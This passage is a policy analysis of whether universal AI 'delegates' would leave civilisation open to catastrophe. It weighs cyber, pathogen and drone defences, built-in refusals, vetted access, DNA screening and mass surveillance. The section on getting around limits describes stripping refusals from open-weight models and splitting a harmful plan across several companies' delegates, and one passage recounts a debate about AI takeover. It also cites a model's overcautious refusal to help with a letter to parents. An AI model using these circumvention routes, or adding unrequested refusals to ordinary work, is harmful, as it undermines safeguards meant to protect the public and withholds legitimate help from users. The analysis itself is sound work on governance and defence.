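Some people think this worry is misplaced because the balance between attack and defense has been stable for centuries. The cost of computing has fallen about ten-million-fold since the 1970s, yet neither hackers nor the people defending against them have gained a decisive advantage. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen about a million-fold with no obvious rise in biological attacks. Deaths in war, as a share of population, varied enormously between 1400 and 2013 but showed almost no long-run trend, even though armies went from swords to tanks and aircraft. One proposed explanation is that every attacker also has to defend something. Invaders must hold what they conquer, and hackers must protect their own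 computers, so a technology that makes attack easier also makes each side more vulnerable.

Some technologies have shifted the balance between attack and defence for a time. Cannons made castles far less useful, and machine guns and barbed wire helped defenders in the First World War. War deaths also depend on how often governments choose to fight, so deaths could stay flat even if attacking became easier or harder. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) questions whether it is useful to judge which side technology favours overall, because "offense-defense balance" can refer to cost, damage, difficulty or the incentive to attack.

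This history is mostly about states, which is the larger problem for universal delegates. In the two-state model of *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, states are worst off when offence has a moderate advantage, because they build large arsenals and still fight large wars. When offence has a big advantage, wars are more likely but tend to be smaller and quicker. Nothing similar limits a lone attacker who wants as many deaths as possible. The explanation for the stability of the balance hardly applies to such a person, who has no territory to hold and may not care what happens afterwards. Rapid-fire guns have greatly increased the number of people a lone killer can shoot in a few minutes, regardless of how the death rate in wars has changed.

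### Software that programmers can prove secure

Defenders have their best prospects in software, but the current situation is not encouraging. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that since April, AI systems have been finding flaws faster than companies and governments can fix them. By 13 November, publicly disclosed flaws in 2026 had passed 100,000, more than double the total for 2025. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to make repairs. Outages that month at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US Federal Aviation Administration suggested that rushed repairs were breaking things. *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) found that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

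Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula counts a flaw as closed once defenders find it, but announcing a flaw also tells attackers where to look. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), a newsletter article from the venture capital firm a16z, describes an operator who used a few hundred AI agents to attack a print-management system on 31 August. The agents wrote attacks for two flaws that had become public four days earlier, and made their first break-in less than four hours after starting. The next morning they broke into 11 organizations in 26 seconds. The security company GreyNoise eventually counted 395 victims in 48 countries, half of them schools. The operator used a cheap model with open weights.

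The victims may have had access to AI as good as the attacker's, but they had not installed a fix. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) notes that there are more vulnerabilities than attackers can exploit. Schools and other slow-moving organizations have therefore probably been safe partly because attackers were busy elsewhere, and agents that can attack hundreds of targets at once remove this protection. Zuckerberg could reply that a school's own delegate would install fixes within minutes. It might, but someone would have to trust it to change working systems without breaking them.

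In the long run, formal verification could let defenders leave this race. A programmer or an AI proves mathematically that a program does what its specification says, and a computer checks the proof. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* describes the aim as proving that vulnerabilities cannot exist, instead of rushing to repair the next one. Cost has been the main obstacle. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) argues that AI is making proof practical on a large scale, because a machine can write the program and the proof together. Microsoft already verifies some of its cryptographic code exactly as its engineers write it, according to its paper *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code*.

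Critical infrastructure is much harder to secure, since it relies on millions of lines of old code. Galois' *High Voltage* describes a project that aims to show AI can reduce the work from years to days, but acknowledges that nobody has yet proved this at scale. Galois sells verification, so it has a commercial reason to be optimistic. But a superintelligence that could find every flaw in old code could presumably also replace it with better code.

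Even a perfect proof covers only what somebody specified. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* notes that people must still trust the specification, the proof checker, the hardware or the physical surroundings, though they have far fewer things to trust than before. Buterin expects flaws to survive where human intentions are complicated and where security matters less, but he thinks neither exception applies to the systems that keep people alive. His view is plausible for a power station's control software. But verified software would probably not have prevented the October 2026 theft from Binance, because the company says an engineer downloaded the attackers' malware himself.

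### Pathogens

Buterin's biological programme begins with better ventilation, filters and ultraviolet lamps, which remove or kill germs in the air. Passive tests would tell people within hours that they had caught something. Sequencing would be used to screen the environment for unfamiliar viruses, which the usual PCR tests cannot do because they detect only known sequences. Buterin estimates that cleaner air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, prompt quarantine by a factor of 3 and a modest boost to immunity by a factor of 1.5. Multiplying these gives an 18-fold reduction. Someone with measles infects about 15 others in a population without immunity, so under these assumptions each case would cause fewer than one new case and the outbreak would die out.

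These are rough estimates, and they depend on nearly universal installation. If half of all transmission took place in homes, buses and other places without the equipment, the fourfold reduction would shrink to 1.6-fold. The total reduction would then be about sevenfold, and each measles case would still infect two people. The separate reductions may also overlap, since someone in quarantine might infect relatives in an unfiltered house.

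A partial reduction could still be very valuable, because infections multiply. Suppose an attacker infects 100 people with a virus that takes five days to pass from one person to the next. If each case infects three others, the twelfth round of infections, after two months, will include about 53 million people. If filters and tests cut the average to 1.2, that round will include about 900 people.

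In an essay that ChainCatcher republished, Buterin imagines a future epidemic that ends within two months even though only 60 percent of people follow basic precautions, such as wearing a mask when an air monitor detects the virus. This fictional defence would work even if many people ignored it, unlike Szilard's secrecy in the story of the easy bomb, which would fail if a few people broke it.

Intelligence can't entirely remove the delays in developing and delivering vaccines. In 2020, regulators first authorized COVID-19 vaccines about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. A superintelligence might design a vaccine in an afternoon, but trials would still take time because human bodies need time to respond, and factories would still have to make and deliver the doses. Defenders need a dose for every person they want to protect, while someone who releases a contagious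 virus can let it copy itself. Zuckerberg's plan for faster approval would remove only part of this delay. Buterin speculates about wearable devices that could print and immediately inject a treatment, which would remove much more, but he admits this is science fiction.

For some agents, a cure might not exist, or might be much harder to find than the agent itself. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* warns that even a very capable protein model may not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker one. Mirror bacteria could be worse, because vaccines might do little against something the immune system cannot recognize. Buterin concedes that his arguments about disease do not cover mirror life, though he thinks it is clearer how people could defend against something that kills less suddenly.

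Buterin does not promise complete protection against biological weapons, and the world would not need it to avoid the devastation described in the vulnerable world hypothesis. If filters, tests and vaccines held a pandemic to 100 million deaths, it would be horrifying but well below Bostrom's threshold for devastation. The weakness of Buterin's programme is that someone has to install ventilation systems in most of the world's buildings before the attack, and it is much cheaper to give people delegate subscriptions that they don't use.

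### Drones

Garfinkel and Dafoe compare drones with missiles. With missiles, more investment by both sides seems to keep helping the attacker. Suppose defenders fire one interceptor at each missile, each interceptor has a 90 percent chance of destroying its missile, and every surviving missile hits its target. If the attacker fires 100 missiles, 10 will hit, and if it fires 1,000, 100 will hit. With two interceptors per missile, only one missile in 100 would hit. But defenders probably cannot launch enough interceptors to stop every missile, because the interceptors would get in each other's way.

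Defensive drones might be able to stop the few attackers. They can hover around a target, coordinate their movements and destroy several attackers in succession. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore consider it plausible, but far from certain, that very large swarms would eventually favour defence. But their example is a fleet at sea, which is much easier to defend than every street and field where people might be.

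Like the city bombs in the earlier arithmetic, and unlike a contagious virus, drones do not reproduce. Killing 1.2 billion people with drones that each killed one person would take at least 1.2 billion drones. A lone attacker would need to buy or build them without anyone noticing, and defenders who destroyed most of them would save most of the intended victims. A self-expanding robot factory could change this, but it would be large and conspicuous.

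### Weapons not yet known

In practice, Majumdar and Chavan's result about attacks that keep growing in number means that defenders can't check whether they have covered every weapon if nobody has a complete list. Blocking every known route would be progress, but defenders still wouldn't know how many were left.

Greater computing power might help defenders, because they would probably discover a new weapon before a lone attacker did. They could then look for a countermeasure in secret. But like Szilard, they would have difficulty keeping the discovery quiet, and there might be no countermeasure. They would also have to decide whether to warn the people who needed protection, since a warning would alert potential attackers as well.

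General resilience avoids some of this trouble. Communications that survive the loss of cables and power stations would be useful after a cyberattack, a war or something new. Nobody can estimate how much such measures would protect against an unknown weapon, and this part of the case for defence rests mainly on the hope that general precautions would limit the damage from any cheap weapon.

### Attackers who accept their own death

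In Majumdar and Chavan's model, defenders can deter an attacker by making the search for a weakness unprofitable, so that there is no attack to stop. Suppose a thief expects to make $1 million from a successful attack that has a 1 percent chance of working. The attempt is worth $10,000 on average, so a thief who would have to spend $20,000 on it should give up. The threat of prison is a further deterrent.

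This reasoning largely fails for the apocalyptic residual. Prison and retaliation do not frighten someone who expects to die in the attack and wants everybody else to die too. If that person values success enormously, even a one in a million chance may seem worthwhile. Righetti's figures on how soon attackers give up suggest that better defences could still discourage some of these people by making the work longer and more tedious.

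Buterin argues that a high probability of even partial failure would strongly deter a powerful AI from attacking. He may well be right, because an AI that already holds a powerful position has a great deal to lose. But the same risk would probably not deter a lone attacker who has already decided to die, and so has almost nothing at stake.

Nuclear deterrence also had few players. Wroe notes that strategists spent whole careers keeping a balance between two, and asks how anyone would manage with 8.3 billion. Retaliation requires knowing who attacked, and defenders could not learn that from a virus in an airport. When the attacker is a private person, the only target may be the city where they live, full of people who had no part in the attack.

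Some would-be attackers want to survive, and deterrence could work on them. But if Bostrom is right that reducing the number of would-be attackers helps little, deterring the more cautious half would leave most of the problem.

### When attack arrives before defence

A world's vulnerability can be temporary. If someone publishes a way to make a deadly virus in 2030 and most buildings have adequate filters by 2035, the vulnerability lasts five years. If the filters come first, the same publication might cause no vulnerability. Both cases end with the same technology, but in the first, civilization may not survive long enough to reach that point. Wroe therefore doubts that an eventual balance would be much comfort, even if it were certain, because the world would first have to get through the transition.

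The risk depends heavily on how long the gap lasts. In the earlier example, with an average of 0.8 catastrophic successes a year, the chance of at least one is about 6 percent in a month, 33 percent in six months and 98 percent in five years. New weapons could also open new gaps. If each gap carried only a 5 percent risk, ten of them would carry a total risk of about 40 percent.

Defenders can try to get a head start. Platformer reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both given selected defenders early access to some models with strong hacking abilities, and Zuckerberg proposes giving the government unfinished versions of new models so that it can repair critical systems early. AISI's comparison of open and closed models suggests that such a head start may last only four to seven months before open-weight models have similar abilities. That may be long enough to repair a great deal of software,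 but it is too short to refit the world's buildings at close to the present speed of construction.

Kokotajlo and the AI researcher Tom Davidson disagreed about a similar delay in their discussion of Buterin's essay. Kokotajlo feared that friendly AIs six months behind a hostile superintelligence would lose to it. Davidson thought that six months would matter little if the physical infrastructure for a takeover took years to build. His point is less reassuring about a private attacker with a virus, because the attacker would need only a small laboratory while the defenders would still be building ventilation systems.

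People also tend to build defences late. In the same discussion, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, asked why, before AI-induced psychosis appeared, nobody had built an AI that could talk people out of it. He added that even COVID-19 had not led to massive investment in fast, pre-emptive defences. Delegates might do better, since they could draw up plans and lobby for them tirelessly. But if everyone got the same delegate on the same day, attackers and defenders would start at the same time, and in biology the attackers would probably have less to build.

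## Could catastrophe be prevented without mass surveillance or world government?

If defences might come too late, civilization would also need ways to stop attacks before they happen. Bostrom argues by elimination that only very strong policing and global governance could do this for every possible black ball.

### The argument by elimination

The vulnerable world hypothesis predicts devastation only if technological development continues and the world stays in the semi-anarchic default condition, which has three features. There are therefore four ways to stabilize the world: restrict technological development, change people's motives, make preventive policing extremely effective, or establish effective global governance. The list is complete almost by definition, because each item removes one of the hypothesis's conditions. Better defences are not on the list because a weapon that everyone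 can cheaply defend against would not make devastation likely.

Bostrom thinks a general halt to technological development is hopeless, because it would require stopping nearly all inventive activity in the world, and the permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He does favour giving up particular lines of research. Laser isotope separation, for example, could make it easier to enrich uranium for bombs, and slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly make up for that. He also recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, since the order in which they arrive can matter even if people eventually invent them all. But if destruction still has the advantage once both kinds of technology are mature, this would only delay the danger.

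Bostrom thinks changing people's motives is no more promising. Halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk only slightly, as calculated earlier, and if one person could devastate civilization alone, the residual would have to shrink to zero. He finds it hard to imagine how anything short of re-engineering human nature worldwide could remove enough potential attackers.

Bostrom also considers narrower measures and finds cases where each would fail. Secrecy fails when somebody else makes the same discovery. Controlling materials is useless if the ingredients are already everywhere, as glass and batteries are. Deterrence does not work on the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilization even if it meant their own ruin. Caution at one laboratory does not restrain the others.

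These exceptions show only that no narrow measure works against everything. Bostrom claims that strong policing and governance are necessary for a general capacity to survive black balls, whatever they turn out to be. He accepts that targeted measures, such as background checks and monitoring in some biological laboratories, can partly protect against particular ones. Someone who worries only about engineered viruses could therefore accept his whole argument and still prefer laboratory controls to universal surveillance. The case for a general capacity is strongest if delegates would keep finding weapons that nobody had planned for. Bostrom also says that he has left out most of the objections to his two remedies, and that readers should not infer that those objections are weak.

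### Limits built into every delegate

Bostrom's paper appeared years before Meta proposed a delegate for everyone, and delegates might change which options it rules out. Suppose people needed a delegate's help to do something as difficult as designing a plague. If every delegate refused, nobody could do it, even though just as many people wanted to. Members of the apocalyptic residual would be no more dangerous than they were before delegates existed.

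In Bostrom's scheme, this is probably a form of preventive policing, since the delegate detects a prohibited act and stops it in advance. But it is much less intrusive than the usual form, because the delegate examines only what its principal asks it to do, which it has to know anyway, and it could refuse without telling anyone. The US government has begun to require something similar of laboratory machines. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes a policy issued on 5 November 2026. Under it, a benchtop synthesizer, which makes DNA in the customer's own laboratory, must refuse any job that an approved screening system has not authorized.

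Built-in limits could also make it easier to give up a dangerous line of research. In the story of the easy bomb, Szilard has to persuade his colleagues one by one. If scientists did most of their research through delegates, one shared limit could keep them all from working on laser isotope separation while leaving the rest of physics open. The same limits would restrain well-meaning people who misjudge a risky project, because a delegate could refuse to help release an untested organism whatever its principal's reasons. Delegates might also require a second person's approval or try to talk their principals out of an attack, though some people would call even a refusal disloyal.

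But limits on delegates cannot make the world safer than it would be without delegates, except by helping to keep new weapons undiscovered. Righetti's estimates suggest that many biologists could already synthesize a dangerous virus without a delegate's help. Nor would limits help much once somebody had published a very simple recipe, such as putting a piece of metal between two sheets of glass, because people could follow it without a superintelligence. Built-in limits are most useful against weapons that remain hard to make even after people know they are possible.

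### How people could get around the limits

Open weights are the most obvious way that limits on a superintelligence could fail, because people can often train away an open model's refusals and its developer can no longer withdraw it. Limits on an open superintelligence would be closer to default settings that users could change.

Even a few unrestricted delegates could undo much of the benefit of limiting the rest, because would-be attackers would look for them. In the earlier example, 8,000 attempts a year, each with a one in 10,000 chance of success, gave a 55 percent yearly chance of catastrophe. Suppose that 99 percent of delegates have limits that work perfectly. If would-be attackers were no more likely than anyone else to have an unrestricted delegate, there would be only 80 dangerous attempts a year, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 0.8 percent. If half of the attackers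 found an unrestricted delegate, there would be 4,000 attempts and a 33 percent chance.

Someone could also build a delegate without limits from the start. At first, only a few companies and governments could afford to, so others might be able to keep track of them. Keeping track would become harder as the cost fell.

Finally, a person could divide a harmful plan into requests that each look harmless. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*, includes a comment from the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt, who raises this problem about DNA orders. Someone could buy pieces from several suppliers and join them later, so that no company saw the whole sequence. A delegate that worked on one project for months would be much better placed to notice such a plan than a supplier that filled a single order. But its principal could give different parts of the plan to different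 companies' delegates. The companies could detect this only by comparing what their customers were doing, which they could not do if customers used the fully private mode that Zuckerberg wants. Catching divided plans would therefore require some of the surveillance that built-in limits were supposed to avoid.

### Staged release and vetted access

Companies that host AI models can also offer dangerous abilities only to people they have checked. They then have to watch a few people closely instead of everyone.

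Cybersecurity provides the clearest examples. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic's generally available models block most cybersecurity work because the skills defenders use to find flaws can also help attackers. Professionals can apply for one of three levels of access with fewer restrictions. According to Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program*, independent researchers can apply only for the Defense Access level, and Anthropic and the US government jointly review every organization that applies for the highest level. Anthropic checks applicants' identities, normally keeps data from their sessions to look for misuse, and can withdraw access.

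The selected defenders seem to have made good use of an earlier programme. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June these organizations had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 more organizations. In biology, OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a similar arrangement that gives approved developers and US government partners access to a specialized model.

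Vetting limits what everyone else can do. Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that OpenAI acknowledged its restrictions on Astra would prevent some legitimate work on security flaws. OpenAI also warned that the safeguards might interrupt tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. A small company's delegate might therefore refuse to test the company's own defences. Vetted access also falls short of superintelligence for everyone, since only approved professionals would have the most dangerous abilities.

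Its main weakness is that it covers only participating companies' models, and other models catch up quickly. *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that the best open model in October 2026 was six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity. That is close to AISI's estimate of four to seven months. On a broad measure of ability, the average gap earlier in 2026 was only four months.

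The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) found that Kimi K3, Moonshot AI's open-weight model, could complete The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack. Only four publicly released closed models had done so in NIST's earlier tests. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded in six or seven. This large difference in reliability might not matter to an attacker who could make ten attempts.

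### Controlling synthetic DNA

Materials are harder to copy than model weights, so controls on them could last longer. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) call synthetic DNA and related molecules an outstanding chokepoint for governing biotechnology. Their organization, Sentinel Bio, wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen orders and customers by 2030, and 90 percent of suppliers to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

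As a rough illustration, suppose that 80 percent of suppliers screen their orders and that each of them catches a dangerous order 90 percent of the time. An order sent to a random supplier would then fail 72 percent of the time. That would be much better than in the MIT study, where almost every company filled a dangerous order. But if a refusal had no further consequences, a buyer could try other suppliers, and ten independent attempts would give a 96 percent chance of getting the DNA. If the first refusal led to an arrest, the chance would stay at 28 percent. Reporting suspicious orders is therefore at least as important as refusing them. It is also important to keep attackers from finding out which suppliers are careless, so Monrad and colleagues want public information about screening to leave some uncertainty.

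If every attacker needed synthetic DNA and only 28 percent got it, the yearly chance of catastrophe in the example with 8,000 attempts would fall from 55 percent to 20 percent. With 80 attempts, it would fall from 0.8 percent to about 0.2 percent. This protection is valuable if few people try but far from enough if thousands do.

NTI explains that the November policy will require anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, check every order above a minimum length, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will test the screening systems, in part by trying to get dangerous orders past them. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

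However, the rules exempt privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. This is a serious gap, because a lone attacker is unlikely to have federal funding. Two bills before Congress could extend the rules to the rest of the US market. According to 王, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University also points out that the policy does not cover synthesizers already in use and that people can alter DNA in many ways without making it from scratch. The Federation of American Scientists' *Securing Cell-Free Biomanufacturing as a Strategic National Capability* (2026) warns more generally that governments lack the information and enforcement capacity to keep up as the technical barriers fall.

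The policy also doesn't take full effect until October 2027. If open models catch up with closed ones in biology as quickly as AISI found they do in cybersecurity, models as good as today's best will be freely available before then.

### Using the time before a capability spreads

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner offers a way to think about these delays. She was responding to a proposal to keep dangerous AI away from malicious people indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into models. Alexandr Wang, who has since become Meta's chief AI officer, co-wrote the proposal.

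Toner agrees that even a single AI-assisted attack could be catastrophic, but thinks permanent restriction would fail because matching any given level of AI ability gets rapidly cheaper. A government can follow the leading developers by watching the largest computing centres, since training the best model of the day keeps getting more expensive. But to prevent AI from helping a novice make smallpox, it would have to keep restricting that ability long after the leading models had surpassed it.

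She compares this to an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could track large stocks and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to investigate anyone with a big enough plot of land, since ordinary soil contains a little uranium. The inspections would become more invasive and less effective.

Suppose the first delegate able to design a pandemic virus cost $1 billion to build, and the cost fell tenfold each year. It would cost $1 million after three years and $10,000 after five. Governments might track everyone able to spend $1 billion on computing, but not everyone able to spend $10,000. These figures are invented, but Toner writes that an ability that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched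 the leading models within a year.

Toner therefore suggests treating the delay as an "adaptation buffer". The buffer begins when people can clearly foresee that AI will have a dangerous ability and ends when malicious people can get it. In between, society should prepare, for example by helping power companies improve their security, stockpiling protective equipment and building systems to detect outbreaks. Better forecasts would make the buffer start earlier. Limited restrictions, such as a delay before a developer publishes a model's weights, would make it end later, though she opposes restrictions meant to last forever. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argues similarly for reducing harm after an ability has spread, by avoiding harmful uses, defending against them or repairing the damage.

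Bostrom describes a similar delay. A new black ball might at first require special equipment and expertise, so for several years only people in certain laboratories could use it. Screening those people carefully would reduce the risk, and society could use that time to introduce a more lasting safeguard. He and Toner differ mainly about what should come next. She hopes ordinary resilience will be enough, while he thinks some vulnerabilities would require far more policing.

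The buffer strategy has worked best so far in software, where defenders can use the strongest models before attackers have anything similar. Even there, publishing a fix can reveal the flaw to attackers. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open model GLM 5.3 had turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the fixes.

Superintelligence could also shorten the buffer. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that if AI speeds up AI research, society will have less time to adapt, and that a leaked system could keep getting more capable after the leak. Delegates might help people prepare faster, but they could do little about a weapon nobody had foreseen, since preparation would start only when somebody used it. Toner is pessimistic about the world's chances if several new dangers arrive within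 a few years, but she still thinks making the most of each buffer is better than restricting access. This seems right for any danger people can eventually defend against, but it leaves open what to do about the others.

### Who would write the limits and enforce them?

Universal limits would require someone to write a list of forbidden acts, check that every delegate followed it, and stop people from using delegates that did not. Agreeing on a short list might be fairly easy. Almost everyone opposes mass murder, so competing companies and even hostile governments could forbid help with it even if they disagreed about everything else.

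The danger is that whoever controlled the list would keep adding to it. In Meta's August essay, Zuckerberg complains that one leading model refused to help with a letter to parents on the grounds that standardized testing is unethical. Such a refusal does nothing to prevent a catastrophe, and if every delegate had the same rule, people could not switch to a competitor. Zuckerberg argues that restricting what people can do with AI leads towards centralization and a loss of checks and balances.

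Enforcing built-in limits is harder than agreeing on them. Some authority would have to find and shut down every unrestricted delegate, in any country and on any private computer. An authority that could do this would be a central enforcer, even if people called it a standards body. On this view, built-in limits would still require Bostrom's two remedies, with the police looking for delegates instead of weapons.

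The American government's actions in June 2026 give this view some support. It ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline. Two weeks later, it let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 Sol to administration-approved customers at the administration's request. OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default. These restrictions were temporary, but they showed that a government could decide who used a powerful model, at least when the developer was under its jurisdiction.

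They also showed how little one government can do alone. Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reports that the cybersecurity expert Alex Stamos said he had reviewed research on Fable and found no risks beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones. If he was right, the order mainly inconvenienced Anthropic's customers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* adds that the White House's voluntary reviews of new models reportedly did not cover open-weight models, which are the hardest to restrict after release.

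The opposing view is that common standards, competing companies and shared chokepoints could provide most of the protection without a single authority. Some DNA suppliers screened orders before any government required it. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that American rules could lead suppliers elsewhere to screen without a treaty, because they want access to the American market. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand have their own screening efforts. Similarly, cloud companies could refuse to host delegates that lack the agreed limits, banks and laboratories could refuse to deal with them, and courts could require developers to post a bond against the harm their delegates might cause.

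Competition can guard against abuse, but it can also weaken standards. NTI notes that responsible DNA suppliers have had to compete with others that skip the safeguards, and that major American suppliers have endorsed a law covering the whole market. This suggests that even a popular standard needs a government to enforce it, though a national government may be enough if most customers are in its territory.

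Computer chips are another chokepoint, but mainly for training new models. Toner points out that export controls cannot stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement. They could more realistically reduce the number of groups that can build a cluster of several hundred thousand chips. Chip controls might therefore limit the first superintelligences to a few groups, but they would do little once someone had published or stolen the weights of a model that could run on a few chips.

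How much enforcement the world needs depends on the weapon. In the earlier example of city bombers, 8,000 attempts a year with a 4.5 percent success rate would almost certainly reach the 300 successes needed for devastation. If standards stopped only one attack in three, the chance of reaching 300 that year would fall to about one in 10,000. Voluntary standards and a few chokepoints might well stop that many, although many cities would still be destroyed. Against a virus that could kill billions after a single release, even a system that stopped 99 percent of attacks might fail if enough people tried.

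The decentralized approach could still work against such a virus if only a few developers could build a delegate capable of designing it, and all of them kept their delegates on their own computers. Governments would then need to supervise only those few companies and guard a few sets of weights, and could leave everyone else alone. But once people could run unrestricted delegates of that kind at home, the authorities could find those delegates only by learning what people were doing on their private computers.

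## Would everyone have to be watched, and would it work?

If people could run unrestricted delegates at home, the most thorough response would be to watch everyone all the time. Bostrom sketches such a system and calls it the High-tech Panopticon, after a prison design that lets one guard see into every cell. He gave its parts Orwellian names to remind readers what else a government could do with it.

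### The High-tech Panopticon

Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones that point in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies the wearer's activity from clues such as hand movements and nearby objects. People may take the tag off only where there are enough other sensors, as there are in most buildings and vehicles.

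When the AI detects something suspicious, it sends the recording to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can ask the wearer through the tag for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. The police may arrest the few people who carry on after repeated warnings. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until they are needed for an investigation. Other people and AI systems watch the officers.

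Whether this would stop an attack depends, as Bostrom notes, on how long the preparations take, how visible they are, and whether they look different from things people should be free to do. If the system had a 20 percent chance of detecting the work in any month, it would detect 93 percent of projects that took a year in a home laboratory. If a delegate cut the work to three months, the system would detect only 49 percent. A weapon that takes an afternoon to make would leave the police a few hours at most to intervene. Work on a vaccine can also look very much like work on a weapon, especially on camera.

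### What it would cost

Bostrom supposes that the cost of watching one person might fall to about $140 a year. Watching 8 billion people would then cost about $1.1 trillion a year, or about 0.9 percent of the $126 trillion in world output that the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* projects for 2026 at market exchange rates. This fits Bostrom's claim that the cost would be below 1 percent. When he made the claim in 2019, the share would have been about 1.2 percent at market exchange rates, and below 1 percent only after adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries.

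The $140 is a guess about future prices. It would have to cover the tag, data transmission, storage, AI analysis, officers and police, at about 1.6 cents per hour of recording. Bostrom argues that at this price the system would plausibly save money, because it could nearly eliminate many crimes and reduce spending on police, courts and prisons. That assumes the system works as intended. But even at ten times the price, it would cost about 9 percent of world output, far less than the losses that count as civilizational devastation, so cost would be a weak objection if the danger were real and nothing else would stop it.

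### A thousand innocent people for every plotter

False alarms are a bigger problem, because plotters are so rare. Take the earlier estimate of 8,000 plotters among 8 billion people, and suppose that in a year the system flags 99 percent of plotters and 0.1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 7,920 plotters and about 8 million innocent people, or about 1,000 innocent people for every plotter.

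Bostrom thinks that after a few great cities had been destroyed, there would probably be strong public support for imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. To reach that ratio, the system could wrongly flag only about 0.01 percent of innocent people. It would still imprison nearly 800,000 of them. If plotters are rarer, the system has to be much more accurate:

| Plotters a year | Innocent people flagged per plotter caught, if the false-alarm rate is 0.1% | False-alarm rate that gives a hundred to one |
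|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 2,400 | 3,400 | 0.003% |
| 160 | 51,000 | 0.0002% |
| 80 | 101,000 | 0.0001% |

These are yearly rates, but the tags would record people every day. If the system wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of innocent people each day, and each day's errors were independent, about 31 percent of them would be flagged at least once in a year. To keep the yearly rate at 0.01 percent, the system could wrongly flag only about one in 3.7 million people each day.

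But a false alarm need not lead to prison. If an officer spent an hour on each of 8 million alarms, about 4,000 full-time officers could handle them, and most people would suffer nothing worse than an unpleasant conversation. Bostrom also suggests sending an anonymized recording to 100 random citizens and alerting the authorities only if at least ten of them think it deserves investigation. If each citizen independently had a 5 percent chance of wrongly suspecting an innocent person, only about 3 percent of false alarms would reach the authorities. If the citizens also recognized nearly every real plotter, there would be about 28 false alarms for each real plotter instead of 1,000. But if each citizen's chance of error were 10 percent, more than half of the false alarms would reach the authorities. The citizens' errors would also not be independent, because a recording that misled one of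 them would probably mislead many.

He also mentions two milder policies, in which the authorities could keep suspects away from dangerous equipment and materials, or make only people on a list of heightened concern wear tags. Either policy would spare most people, but the authorities would still need a way to draw up the list, and they would miss anyone who had never seemed suspicious.

The system would also miss 80 of the 8,000 plotters. If each of them destroyed a city of four million people, 320 million would die, which is below the threshold for devastation. If the weapon were instead a virus that could kill billions, and half of all attempts succeeded, keeping the yearly risk to 1 percent would mean missing no more than one plotter in 400,000. Treating weaker signs as suspicious would catch more plotters but also produce more false alarms.

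### People, conversations, computers or laboratories

A tag records what a person does, but it would miss most of a delegate's planning. Bostrom argues that the authorities would not need to break encryption, because they could see everything people typed and everything on their screens. This works less well if a principal can give one spoken instruction and look at nothing for a month. The tag would record only the instruction and any laboratory work that followed. If the principal hired several companies to do the physical work, each employee's tag might show only a harmless part of it.

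Conversations with the delegate would reveal a plan earlier, and a company that hosts the delegate can check them automatically. These checks do not cover people who run open models themselves. A big data centre is hard to hide, but the amount of computing power it uses does not show what the computing is for. Meta's largest open model already runs on two desktop computers, so inspectors looking for a similar model would have to search homes.

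Watching laboratories would affect far fewer people. Bostrom would begin with partial measures like this, along with tracking key equipment and improving protections for whistleblowers. Righetti estimates that about 400,000 people could already make a dangerous virus. If a system watched only those people and wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of them a year, it would flag about 400 people, compared with 8 million if it watched everyone.

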